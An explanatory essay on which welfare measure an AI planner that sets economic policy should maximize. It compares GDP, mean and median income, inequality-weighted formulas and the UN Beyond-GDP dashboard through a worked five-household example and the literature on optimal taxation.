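# Which Welfare Measure Should an AI System Optimizing Economic Policy Be Given?

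## What a welfare measure does in an AI system that sets economic policy

A welfare measure is a number that represents how well a society is doing. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Others include mean income, median income, and formulas that give extra weight to people who have little. Governments publish such numbers, and economists use them to compare one tax system or benefit rule with another. In recent years, researchers have also built AI systems that search for good economic policies by themselves. These systems can't search without a welfare measure, because it determines which policies count as better.

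The policy an AI system sets depends heavily on its welfare measure. Two systems with the same data and the same model of the economy can set quite different taxes if one maximizes total income and the other maximizes the income of the poorest person.

### The loop around the measure

Economists treated tax design as a maximization problem long before anyone used AI for it. *Optimal Labor Income Taxation* (Piketty and Saez, 2012) describes the standard theory, in which the tax system should maximize a formula for social welfare within the government's budget, taking into account how people respond to taxes and transfers. Those responses make the problem difficult, because redistribution can raise welfare but can also weaken the incentive to earn income.

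An AI system that optimizes economic policy can change certain policy settings, such as the tax rate in each income bracket. A model of human behavior predicts how people will react to a given policy, and those reactions determine the predicted outcomes for each person. A formula turns the outcomes into a score. A search procedure uses the score to pick the next policy to try, and the process repeats until the score stops rising.

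*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small economy in which copies of a small language model play a government and a hundred workers. The government sets the marginal tax rates (the share it takes of the next dollar earned) in seven brackets modeled on the US federal ones. Each worker has a skill level, drawn from a distribution fitted to 2023 US census survey data, and a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Workers look at the tax rates and choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, and their income is their skill level multiplied by their hours. The government divides the tax revenue equally among everyone.

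Next comes the scoring. Each worker has a utility, a number for how well off that worker is. In the simplest version it rises with income after tax, though by less and less as income grows, and it falls with hours worked. The score divides each worker's utility by the same worker's income before tax and adds up the results:

social welfare = u₁/z₁ + u₂/z₂ + … + u_N/z_N

Here u is utility, z is income before tax and N is the number of workers. The utility of someone who earns 20,000 therefore counts five times as much as the utility of someone who earns 100,000. This factor of five comes from the designers, not from census data.

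The planner, a model that plays the government, uses plain language to search for a tax schedule. At the start of each simulated "tax year" it reads a record of past schedules and their scores, then moves each bracket's rate by up to 20 points. When the year lasted only 8 steps, schedules were scored before workers had time to finish adjusting their hours, and the planner reached 62% of the best attainable score. At 128 steps it reached 90%, and longer years did not improve the score. When Karten and colleagues removed the sentence telling the planner to settle on the highest-scoring schedule, the result fell from about 85% of the optimum to 63%.

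The measure is only one part of this loop, and other parts can fail even if the measure is perfect. For instance, the simulated workers can change their hours, but they cannot emigrate or hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist, an earlier tax planner with the same two levels of government and workers, produces a ranking of tax schedules that depends both on which welfare formula the designers pick and on people having no responses beyond those in the model. Better data and richer simulations can help with modeling behavior, but they help much less with choosing the formula.

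Designers pick different formulas. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a planner sets taxes for simulated workers who gather wood and stone and build houses. Its score combines productivity with income equality and doesn't weight individual workers. One rival method markedly reduced output by prioritizing equality, so it ranked lower on "social welfare". It might have ranked higher under a formula that gave equality more weight, even with every simulated house and income unchanged.

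### Planners, advisers, and two uses of a number

All of these systems are AI planners, meaning that their builders train or instruct them to choose policy that maximizes a stated objective. Because the objective is written down as a formula, critics can read it and object to it. An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a language model, that recommends policy without a formally stated objective. A minister who asks a chatbot whether to cut fuel subsidies is using an AI adviser. Its advice will still favor some people over others, but critics can't look up by how much because no formula states it.

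Whether an AI system is a planner or an adviser depends more on its setup than on its technology. The government in the LLM Economist is an ordinary language model, and it counts as a planner because its prompt contains a score to maximize. If the same model were asked for a sensible tax schedule without being given a score, it would be an adviser.

A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, is a borderline case. It applies an automated method with multiple agents to 24 labor, welfare and tax interventions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) The scenarios run from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labor, and the paper recommends a strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays cash to people whose income falls below a threshold. The paper's aims, which its abstract states in words,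 are to "secure consumer welfare and democratise the gains of technological progress". This wording doesn't specify how much consumer welfare would be worth giving up for a wider spread of the gains, but ranking the 24 interventions requires an answer.

Human experts face the same gap. Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven policies on agency, welfare, durability and feasibility in an essay with the same title. If one policy does well on welfare and badly on feasibility, and another does the reverse, ranking them requires an exchange rate between welfare and feasibility.

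The effect of leaving something out of a welfare measure also depends on how people use the measure. When a statistical office publishes GDP, ministers and voters read the figure alongside unemployment, hospital waiting times and what they see on their own street, so they can make up for much of what it leaves out. A planner that maximizes GDP chooses policies by that figure alone. Anything missing from the formula has a weight of zero, so the planner will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in GDP. This is why a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want, can work badly as a target even if it works well in a report.

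*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes a developer that builds a recommendation system to maximize user engagement on a social network. The system increases engagement, but it also increases political polarization. Merely reporting engagement figures each month would not have polarized anyone. The paper uses such cases to separate the question of whether an AI system does what its operator wants from the question of whether what it does is good for everyone it affects. An AI planner with a badly chosen welfare measure can do exactly what its operator wants and still be bad for some of the people it affects.

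### The basic terms

If three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 90, their mean income is the total divided by the number of people, or 40. Their median income is the middle one when the incomes are ranked, or 20. If the richest person's income doubles to 180, the mean rises to 70 and the median stays at 20.

The Gini coefficient is an index of income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and near 1 when one person in a large population has all of it. It equals the average income gap between every possible pair of people (including each person's zero gap with themselves), divided by twice the mean income. For incomes of 10, 20 and 90, it is 0.44. Doubling all three incomes leaves it at 0.44, so the Gini doesn't measure how rich a society is, and a planner needs to combine it with something else.

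A social welfare function is a formula that turns the welfare levels of all individuals into one number or ranking for society. Korinek and Balwit explain that the function scores every available choice, and the choice with the highest score is by definition the one society would adopt. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. If we also assume that an extra dollar does the same good for anybody, maximizing it means maximizing total consumption, "without any regard for distributive concerns". The maximin version, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person.

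A person's welfare weight is how much the measure rises when that person gets one more unit of income. In a mean of three incomes, each person's weight is one third. In the median, the middle person has a weight of one and the other two have zero, for changes too small to alter the ranking. In formulas that favor the worse-off, a person's weight falls as their income rises, and a parameter called inequality aversion sets how fast.

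### Why data cannot pick the measure

The clearest proposal to build AI around social welfare functions is in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 textbook by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks suggests that AI could estimate how well off people would be under different policies and calculate the social total. Developers could also reward AI systems in training for their effect on social welfare, even systems whose main job is something else, such as earning a profit. An advanced AI could even have maximizing a social welfare function as its own objective. Part of the appeal is that outsiders could check the system's recommendations against an explicit function.

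Hendrycks illustrates the idea with an AI that helps a city planning committee choose between three projects. The AI has estimated the wellbeing of the community's three residents under each one:

| Project | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health clinic | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Education program | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| Green park | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

The park ranks first by total wellbeing but last by the wellbeing of the worst-off resident, where the education program ranks first. Both measures use the same nine estimates, and more accurate estimates would not show which measure to use. The committee has to make a value judgment about whether Cara's large gain from the park makes up for Ana's loss.

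Tax theory has the same split inside a single formula. For a simplified economy, the economist Emmanuel Saez derived the best marginal tax rate at a given income, which Karten and colleagues use as a benchmark for their planner:

best rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

The elasticity e measures how strongly taxable income reacts to tax rates, and a describes how quickly high incomes thin out toward the top. Economists can estimate both from data. G is the average welfare weight on people above that income, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. With the same evidence about the economy, say an a of 1.5 and an e of 0.25, the best rate still depends on G. It is 73% if an extra dollar for people above that income counts for nothing (G = 0), 57% if it counts half as much as a dollar for the average person (G = 0.5), and zero if it counts exactly as much (G = 1).

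Piketty and Saez describe these weights as capturing how much society values redistribution, and they stress that theory and evidence can do little to settle the political debate over taxes and transfers. They also discuss how many economists have tried to avoid choosing weights by deriving results that hold for any weights. In most cases, these results are too general to yield practical advice. A planner has to output a specific tax rate, so it cannot leave the weights open.

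Researchers can measure the weights to some extent. Hendrycks points out that economists use observed preferences to estimate how much priority a typical person gives to the worse-off. Such a study can show what people value, but it can't establish that the typical person's view should govern everyone else, including those who would lose by it. A planner's designers would still have to decide whether to follow even a perfect survey.

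Even so, some measures are better than others. Korinek and Balwit expect members of a society to agree on many of the most important comparisons, such as that saving lives is desirable, but to disagree on others. People may all prefer A to both B and C but disagree on how B and C compare. Shared judgments can rule out a bad measure, but they will often leave more than one to choose from. Hendrycks also lists the basic choices as still open: which theory of wellbeing to use, whether to favor the worse-off, and whether anything besides individual welfare counts.

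### The five-household economy

A small example makes the disagreements between welfare measures easier to see. An economy has five households, and a planner can do nothing or adopt one of three policies. The table gives each household's income in thousands after everyone has responded to the policy. These incomes already include the responses predicted by the behavioral model, so only the scoring remains. The households stay in the same order under every option, so the first is always the poorest and the third is always in the middle.

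| | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Household 4 | Household 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Policy A | 9 | 18 | 28 | 42 | 153 |
| Policy B | 8 | 18 | 40 | 44 | 105 |
| Policy C | 18 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 93 |

Policy A brings a very large gain to the richest household and a small one to the fourth, while the other three lose a little. Policy B helps the middle household most and leaves the two poorest worse off. Under Policy C, the three poorest households gain and the two richest lose. For any two options, at least one household does better under each, so no option would have unanimous support. A planner must weigh one household's gain against another's loss, and the common welfare measures will disagree about which option is best.

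## What is counted for each person

The table for the five-household economy shows only each household's income. A planner could count free time, years of life or satisfaction with life instead, and might then choose a different policy. The planner must choose a per-person index before combining people's figures, and no formula for combining them can restore what the index omits.

### Output, income and consumption

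Statisticians calculate GDP for a whole economy rather than building it up from individuals. They add up the value of goods and services for final use, so that the flour in a loaf of bread doesn't count twice, and divide by the population to get GDP per head. This isn't the amount each person receives, since part of it replaces worn-out machines and part goes to foreign owners. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official US estimates of national income and warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from such a figure.

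GDP also omits most unpaid work. If two neighbors start paying each other for childcare they used to do themselves, GDP rises, although the children get the same care. GDP mostly omits free digital services too. Felling a forest adds the value of the timber to GDP and subtracts nothing for the lost trees. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, explains that GDP captures output but not the natural and other capital that a country may use up to produce it.

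Household disposable income is closer to what people live on. It consists of wages, profits, rents and cash benefits, minus taxes. It usually leaves out services that the government provides for free. Suppose a government cuts a family's taxes by 2,000 a year but closes the free nursery they use, and a private place costs 6,000 a year. The family's disposable income goes up by 2,000, but they are 4,000 worse off.

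Consumption is what people use in a year, whether they pay for it from income, savings or loans. It is a better measure than income for a retired couple living on their savings, whose income may be close to zero. But it can make a family look comfortable in the year it spends its last savings on a hospital bill.

In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi argued that official statistics should put less emphasis on production and more on people's well-being. There are several ways to measure well-being, based on different ideas of what it is.

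### Adding leisure and length of life

The economists Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, a paper they published in its final form in 2016, combine consumption with leisure and length of life. They imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population, without knowing whether that means being rich or poor, or dying young or old. In each year of life this person has a utility of

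u = ū + log c + v(ℓ)

Here c is consumption, ℓ is time outside paid work, v(ℓ) is the value of that time, and ū is a constant that helps set how much a year of life is worth. Because of the logarithm, doubling a poor person's consumption adds as much utility as doubling a rich person's.

Jones and Klenow then ask by what factor, λ, they would have to multiply everyone's consumption in the United States to make this person indifferent between living there and living in another country. In a simplified case with no growth and no discounting of the future, log λ is the sum of four terms. The table shows them with figures for France, mostly from 2005.

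| Part | Term in log λ | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | (e − e_US) / e_US × average u | 80 years | 77 years |
| Consumption per person | log c − log c_US | 60% of US level | 100% |
| Leisure | v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US) | 535 hours worked | 877 hours worked |
| Inequality | ½ × (σ_US² − σ²) | 0.42 | 0.54 |

In these terms, e is life expectancy, σ measures how widely consumption varies between people, and "average u" is the average yearly utility in the other country. Hours worked are per person, including people without jobs.

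French GDP per head was 67% of the US figure, and consumption per head was 60%. When Jones and Klenow did the full calculation with household surveys, longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each added roughly ten percentage points, bringing French welfare to 92% of the US level. This means the imagined person would accept life in France as readily as life in the United States with 8% less consumption.

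GDP per head still tracks this measure closely across countries, with a correlation of 0.98. That supports using GDP to rank countries roughly, but it is less relevant to a planner comparing policies within one country. Jones and Klenow point out that long working hours and high investment raise GDP but reduce leisure and current consumption, and GDP doesn't reflect those losses. Economic policy can change both working hours and investment. Even among the 13 countries with detailed data, the two measures differed by a median of around 35%.

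Under this formula, an extra year of life adds u, and u rises with consumption, so a planner that maximized the sum of lifetime utilities would favor extending a rich person's life over a poor person's. Jones and Klenow find a version of this problem in the poorest countries, where calculated yearly utility is so low that living 50 years instead of 80 barely lowers the score. They call this result extreme and also calculate scores that value the missing years at the US level of utility, which puts poor countries further behind.

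Their measure also assumes that everyone has the same preferences. It uses length of life as its only indicator of health and leaves out the natural environment, public safety and political freedom.

### Life satisfaction and capabilities

Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 to 10. Layard and De Neve (2023) favor this measure in *The Case for Wellbeing* and consider it democratic because each person, rather than an analyst, decides how much health, money or friendship matters. Income differences explain only about 2% of the variation in life satisfaction within countries, while mental health, physical health and relationships explain about 20%. These shares don't measure the effect of an extra dollar on a poor family, but they suggest that an index of income alone misses much of what makes lives go well or badly.

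The answers are noisy. When researchers asked the same people again two weeks later, the correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.55. But friends' ratings of a person's happiness agree fairly well with the person's own, and low scores help predict events such as divorce and quitting a job.

Some economists use the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, to compare policies that affect both the quality and the length of life. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Someone who lives a year at level 7 has 7 WELLBYs, so giving one person that extra year counts as much as raising seven people by one point for a year. This arithmetic treats a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 8 to 9, and treats 0 as the level at which being alive is worth nothing. If that level is 2, the extra year counts for 5 instead of 7, and a planner would move money from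 saving lives to improving them. The satisfaction question alone doesn't show what that level is.

Sen objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction because people get used to hardship. Someone who has been poor for decades may expect little and report being content. Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading or taking part in public life. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but still has the capability to be well nourished because they could choose to eat.

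Capabilities are hard to count. Surveys mostly record what people do, not the options they turned down, and Sen declined to fix a single list of capabilities or a set of weights for them. The best-known index inspired by the capability approach, the UN's Human Development Index, combines income, education and life expectancy. Its equal weights are simple to explain, but the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls them essentially arbitrary.

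### Smaller choices that change the ranking

Two planners that both count income can still reach different conclusions if they differ on whose income it is and what it buys. For example, four people who live together share a kitchen and a heating bill, so they don't need four times the income of someone living alone. One common adjustment divides household income by the square root of the number of members. A family of four with an income of 20 thousand then counts as four people living on 10 thousand each.

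Suppose that in the five-household economy the two poorest households have four members each, and the other three are people living alone.

| Way of counting, in thousands | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over 5 households | 43 | 41 |
| Mean over 11 people, adjusted for household size | 21.9 | 22.5 |

Policy B ranks first if the planner counts households, and Policy C ranks first if it counts people and adjusts for household size. Eight of the eleven people live in the two poorest households, which gain under C and lose under B. Dividing total income by the eleven people would still put B ahead, at 19.5 against 18.6.

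Even the adjusted figure assumes that household members share their income equally. A woman whose husband controls all the money counts as rich if he is rich. Measuring each person's income separately would avoid that assumption, but a child with no income would then look destitute.

A single national price index can also misstate changes in what a family can buy. If food prices rise by 20% and other prices stay the same, living costs rise by 10% for a family that spends half its budget on food and by 2% for one that spends a tenth. If both families' incomes rise by 5%, the first can buy less than before and the second can buy more, but a planner that adjusts both incomes with the national index will record the same percentage change in real income for each.

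Unpaid work is difficult to account for, even in indexes meant to include it. Jones and Klenow count housework and childcare as leisure, so an hour of scrubbing floors has the same value as an hour in the park. If a policy closes care homes and daughters take over the work, a measure of this kind will count the lost earnings of those who leave their jobs, but not how tiring their new work is.

A planner also needs a time horizon and a discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. A benefit of 100 that arrives in 30 years is worth 74 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only 41 at 3%. An investment that costs 60 now is worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Data from a short period can also distort long-run results. Jones and Klenow's index projects a whole lifetime from one year's data and holds leisure and mortality at each age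 fixed. They acknowledge in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016) that it therefore handles periods of change badly.

Finally, someone has to decide who belongs to the society. If the poorest household in the example emigrates, mean income rises from 40 to 47.5 thousand, although nobody earns more. Whether the planner should treat that as progress depends on whether the emigrants still count. The same question arises for temporary workers, people not yet born, and foreigners who breathe the country's pollution. The UN group wants countries to publish indicators of their effects on other countries, but says comprehensive ones don't yet exist.

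### The UN dashboard

The UN group's answer to these problems is a dashboard of 31 indicators that governments publish side by side. Close to half of them come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The dashboard covers current well-being, equality, the resources a country leaves to the future, and three founding principles: peace, human rights and respect for the planet. The indicators include life satisfaction, healthy life expectancy, the murder rate, time spent on unpaid housework and care, and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day.

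The dashboard includes disposable income per head, which is a mean. It also includes the Gini coefficient and a poverty rate as separate indicators, so a reader can see when income growth comes with more inequality or poverty. The group acknowledges that disposable income should in future include the value of public services, especially health and education.

A planner needs good data as well as the right list of indicators. GDP figures come out every quarter, while several of the dashboard's indicators arrive two to four years late. Only 46% of countries have data on unpaid work, and those countries collect it about once every five years on average. A planner that relied on the full dashboard would often have to guess the effects of its last policy before choosing the next one.

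The group recommended developing a few headline numbers to accompany the dashboard, but its members could not agree on which. One option was disposable income per head adjusted for inequality, which would raise the figure for countries less unequal than a fixed reference level and lower it for more unequal ones. A broader option would also reduce the figure for poor performance in areas such as health and environmental quality. The group writes that combining income and inequality "requires judgments about the degree of inequality aversion in a society".

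Governments have not settled the matter either. According to a United Nations transcript of the report's presentation in May 2026, a group of middle-income countries wanted the new measures to help decide who gets cheap development loans. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, said this should not be the measures' main purpose. Governments would care more about a headline number if money depended on it.

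In September 2026, after more than 160 submissions from governments and others, the United Nations (2026) reported that views were still divided over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single composite index. Talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed on November 10 to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

### Why a planner cannot maximize a dashboard

An AI planner needs a rule for cases where one indicator improves and another gets worse, and the dashboard doesn't include such a rule. Three of its indicators show the difficulty in the five-household economy. The poverty line is 15 thousand, half of what the median income would be if the planner did nothing.

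| | Mean income (thousands) | Gini | Households in poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Policy A | 50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Policy B | 43 | 0.41 | 20% |
| Policy C | 41 | 0.32 | 0% |

Policy C is better than doing nothing on all three of the dashboard's indicators, so any planner that cares only about these indicators should reject doing nothing. But if we compare any two of A, B and C, each is better than the other on at least one indicator.

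One solution is to supply weights. For example, the planner could multiply mean income by (1 − k × Gini), where k sets how much inequality counts. With k = 1, Policy C scores highest, at about 28, against 25 for both A and B. With k = 0.5, Policy A scores highest, at about 38, against 34 for both B and C.

The planner can also be given a threshold or an order of priorities. If it must keep the Gini at or below 0.45 and then maximize mean income, it chooses Policy B. If it must first minimize poverty and use income only to break ties, it chooses Policy C. If income comes first, it chooses Policy A.

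Layard and De Neve argue that the weights can only come from a single underlying objective, and that the best candidate is how people feel about their lives. They are right that a consistent choice needs some way to trade one indicator against another, but the weights could also come from a vote, or from surveys of what people would give up for better health or cleaner air. Developers could also use a statistical method to derive the weights from the data, though the UN group warns that this only leaves the value judgments implicit.

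## The mean and the median

If the designers of an AI planner count only income, they still have to turn the incomes in the five-household economy into one number. The two most familiar ways are the mean and the median, and here they lead to different policies.

| | Mean (thousands) | Median (thousands) | Households that gain | Households that lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 30 | – | – |
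| Policy A | 50 | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Policy B | 43 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Policy C | 41 | 31 | 3 | 2 |

A planner that maximizes the mean adopts Policy A, under which the three poorest households lose. A planner that maximizes the median adopts Policy B, under which the two poorest lose. Neither planner chooses Policy C, the only one that helps the two poorest households.

### The compensation test

The mean looks hard to defend here, since 53 of the 55 thousand in gains under Policy A go to the richest household, Household 5. The best defense starts from the fact that Household 5 could make up the three losers' combined loss of 5 thousand and still be 48 thousand ahead.

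In 1939 and 1940 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Hendren (2019), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, describes the usual way of applying it, which is to add up what everyone would be willing to pay for the policy and subtract the government's costs, ignoring who gains. If income is all that counts and the population is fixed, this is equivalent to maximizing mean income.

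The argument should appeal even to someone who cares only about the poor. Suppose the government adopts Policy A and then transfers 19 thousand from household 5 to the three poorest households.

| Income in thousands | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Household 4 | Household 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 18 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 93 |
| Policy A with transfers | 18 | 25 | 31 | 42 | 134 |

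Nobody is worse off than under Policy C, and the two richest households are better off. A different set of transfers, totaling 14 thousand, would make Policy A at least as good as Policy B for every household. If transfers cost nothing, a larger total can pay for any distribution that a smaller total can.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Redistributing money through taxes and benefits does weaken the incentive to earn. *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that, in a standard model, this is not a reason to choose programs that favor the poor instead.

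In their model, people differ in how much they can earn per hour, and the government can observe their incomes but not their abilities. It chooses a program and an income tax together, using any social welfare function, even one that counts only the worst-off person. Suppose it can choose between a program with net benefits of 80, mostly for the poor, and one with net benefits of 100, mostly for the rich. It should choose the second and adjust the tax at each income level so that people at that level are exactly as well off as they would have been under the first program. Earning more then pays as much as it would have under the first program, so nobody has a reason to work less. The government has 20 left over, which it can use to cut everyone's taxes.

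Kaplow (2004) gives simpler examples in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy*. If a public good is worth $100 to each person and costs $90 per person, a tax of $90 each makes everyone $10 better off. A larger police force might be worth 1% of income to everybody, because people with higher incomes have more that could be stolen. An extra tax of 1% of income would cancel the benefit at every income level. Someone who earns another $100 pays $1 more in tax and gets protection worth $1 more, so the tax doesn't discourage work. If the police cost less than the tax raises, the government can return the difference and everyone gains.

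On this view, governments should choose roads, parks and regulations by their total net benefits and leave redistribution to taxes and transfers. This is the most serious argument for giving a planner the mean as its welfare measure.

But the proof supports the mean only for choosing programs, not for setting taxes. The government in the proof chooses programs by unweighted totals, but it sets taxes using a social welfare function that can favor the poor to any degree. The proof doesn't show which welfare measure to give a planner that sets the taxes itself, like the one in the LLM Economist. If that planner used mean income for taxes as well, an extra dollar would count the same whoever received it. Saez's formula would then give a tax rate of zero, leaving no revenue to compensate the losers.

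### When nobody pays the compensation

A policy passes the compensation test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. If the government adopts Policy A without any transfers, household 1 has to live on 9 thousand, even though household 5 could have compensated it.

Hylland and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their result applies only to a government that makes "one grand decision" about taxes and programs. If decisions about taxes and programs were completely independent, they write, a group with distributional goals should pursue those goals in both areas. An AI system that controls only one policy tool, such as a transport budget or a set of import tariffs, is in that position. It can't raise the income tax on air travelers to compensate bus passengers, and it may not know whether the finance ministry will.

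The US government has used unweighted totals in transport. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow 2022) describes federal guidelines that value an hour saved at $25 for relatively poor people on buses and $63 for richer people at airports. An AI using these values would score a bus project that saves 100,000 hours at $2.5 million and an airport project that saves 50,000 hours at $3.15 million. It would choose the airport project, although the bus project would save twice as much time. The standard defense is that the air traveler can work the extra hour, earn $63, and pay at least $25 of it in tax that goes to the bus rider.

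According to Liscow, taxes fall far short of doing this. Many Americans believe people have a right to the money they earn and resist heavy redistribution through taxes, yet they support redistribution in transport, food and housing. Liscow estimates that the US tax code is only about one ninth as redistributive as it would have to be if taxes did all the redistribution. The figure depends on how much redistribution one thinks is right, so someone who wants less would find a smaller gap. Liscow recommends modest redistribution in many policy areas rather than a great deal in one.

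Kaplow's reply in *A Unified Perspective on Efficiency, Redistribution, and Public Policy* (Kaplow, 2020) is that the totals are only the first of two steps. The analyst first imagines the policy together with a tax change that cancels its effects on distribution, and checks whether any money is left over. The analyst then separately judges the difference between that imaginary tax change and the real one. This is a sound way to separate efficiency from distribution, and it doesn't assume that anyone will really cancel the effects. A planner that maximizes the mean does only the first step.

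The other reply is a guess that political systems may drift toward a stable amount of redistribution, so that one program's effects on distribution are offset in the long run. Kaplow admits that this view is "in some respects Panglossian". Losses might also even out by themselves if different people lose each time. This is less likely when the scoring method favors the same people in every decision, as it does when an air traveler's hour always counts for more than a bus rider's.

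Even when someone does pay the compensation, it can cost the winners more than the losers receive. Equitable Growth's *Efficiency, inequality, and the costs of redistribution* notes that the original test treats compensation as a lump sum. If taxes discourage enough work, compensating the losers could leave everyone worse off. Hendren therefore includes the cost of moving money through the tax system in the test, and finds that gains to the poor should count for more than gains to the rich even when the goal is only efficiency. Based on US tax returns for 2012, they should count for roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much.

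Even with costs of that size, Policy A with transfers is better than Policy C. If household 5 had to give up 2 thousand for every thousand that reached a poorer household, the transfers in the table above would cost it 38 thousand, leaving it with 115 thousand, compared with 93 thousand under Policy C. The problem with Policy A in this economy is that the transfers may never happen.

An income tax also can't compensate people for losses that have nothing to do with their income. Kaplow gives the example of better parks, paid for by a tax equal to the average benefit at each income level. People who love the outdoors gain, and people with the same income who would rather watch television may lose. Economists are still working out how much such differences in taste matter. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) studies price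 controls, special taxes on particular goods and benefits in kind alongside the best possible income tax. It finds that governments should leave goods markets undistorted if differences in people's tastes meet certain conditions, so the case for redistributing only through the income tax depends on how tastes differ.

If designers expect the government to compensate the losers, they can add the payments to each household's predicted income before scoring the policies. Policy A with transfers would then be a separate option, and it would score higher than Policy C on any measure that rises whenever some households gain and none lose. If designers don't expect the payments, they shouldn't let the planner choose as if households will receive them.

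### Equal weights are still weights

People sometimes prefer the mean because it seems neutral. It treats every dollar alike, so the designers don't appear to have taken a side. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, reject this. They write social welfare as an average in which the planner multiplies each person's utility by a weight of its choosing:

welfare = average of w(x) × u(x)

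Here u(x) is the utility of person x and w(x) is that person's weight. Setting every weight to 1 is one choice among many, and it steers resources to whoever gets the most utility from them. Training a machine-learning model to be accurate on average involves the same kind of choice. When the model can't be right about everyone, maximizing average accuracy determines which people it will be wrong about, even if no one intended that.

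Weighting every dollar of income equally can mean weighting people's well-being very unequally, which someone might defend but which isn't neutral. Jones and Klenow's formula, for example, uses the logarithm of consumption, so an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for someone who consumes $10,000 a year as for someone who consumes $100,000. A planner that values the two dollars equally therefore gives a unit of the richer person's utility ten times the weight of a unit of the poorer person's.

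### The case for the median

A few extreme incomes can't move the median much. Excluding household 5, the mean income falls from 25 thousand to 24.25 thousand under Policy A, so the whole rise in the overall mean comes from that household. The median falls from 30 thousand to 28 thousand, which is closer to what most of the households experience. The median is also less sensitive to bad data. If a clerk types household 5's income as 1,000 thousand instead of 100 thousand, the mean rises from 40 thousand to 220 thousand, while the median stays at 30 thousand.

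The median is also easy to explain. Voters can compare it with their own income and see roughly where they stand, which is hard to do with GDP per head. Where means and medians have diverged, the median has better shown how an ordinary household was doing.

Medical data can be lopsided in the same way as incomes. *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Liu and Kennedy, 2021) analyzes a trial in which adults with HIV received either the drug zidovudine alone or a combination of treatments. The outcome was each patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, after about 96 weeks. Among women, the mean count was 341 with the combination and 292 with zidovudine alone, but the medians were nearly equal, at 313 and 312.

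The medians describe a typical patient better, but they are more doubtful as a target. The gap of 49 in the means suggests that some women did far better on the combination, yet a doctor who looked only at the medians would see almost no reason to prescribe it. The median is insensitive to large gains for a minority, whether they are billionaires or very sick patients.

### What a median-maximizing planner ignores

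A small gain or loss changes the median only if it goes to household 3. Policy B leaves household 1 with 8 thousand. If it left household 1 with nothing, the median would still be 40 thousand and the planner would still choose Policy B.

Such a planner can also raise the median by taking from the poor. Starting from the do-nothing incomes, it could move 5 thousand from household 1 to household 3. The poorest household would drop from 10 to 5 thousand, and the median would rise from 30 to 35 thousand.

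Helping the poor can lower the median. If household 3 gives 4 thousand to household 1, the five incomes become 14, 20, 26, 40 and 100 thousand, and the median falls from 30 to 26 thousand. The median therefore violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person should not lower social welfare if it doesn't reverse their ranks. The mean only just satisfies the principle, because a transfer leaves it unchanged.

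A planner that maximized the median would take this to an extreme if it had enough power. Suppose it could divide the economy's 200 thousand among the five households however it liked, without changing how much people earned in total. It could raise the median to at most about 67 thousand, and only by splitting everything equally among three households and leaving the other two with nothing. The mean would still be 40 thousand, so a planner that maximized the mean would have no reason to oppose this division or to seek it.

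### The change in the median and the median change

A rising median doesn't even show that most people gained. Suppose a policy changes three people's incomes from 10, 20 and 30 to 21, 19 and 29. The median rises from 20 to 21 because the first person now has the middle income, but the other two people have lost income.

The change in the median is +1 here, but the median change is −1, the middle value of the individual gains and losses (+11, −1 and −1). The two can also differ in the opposite direction. If the incomes instead become 11, 31 and 19, two of the three people gain, so the median change is positive, but the median falls from 20 to 19.

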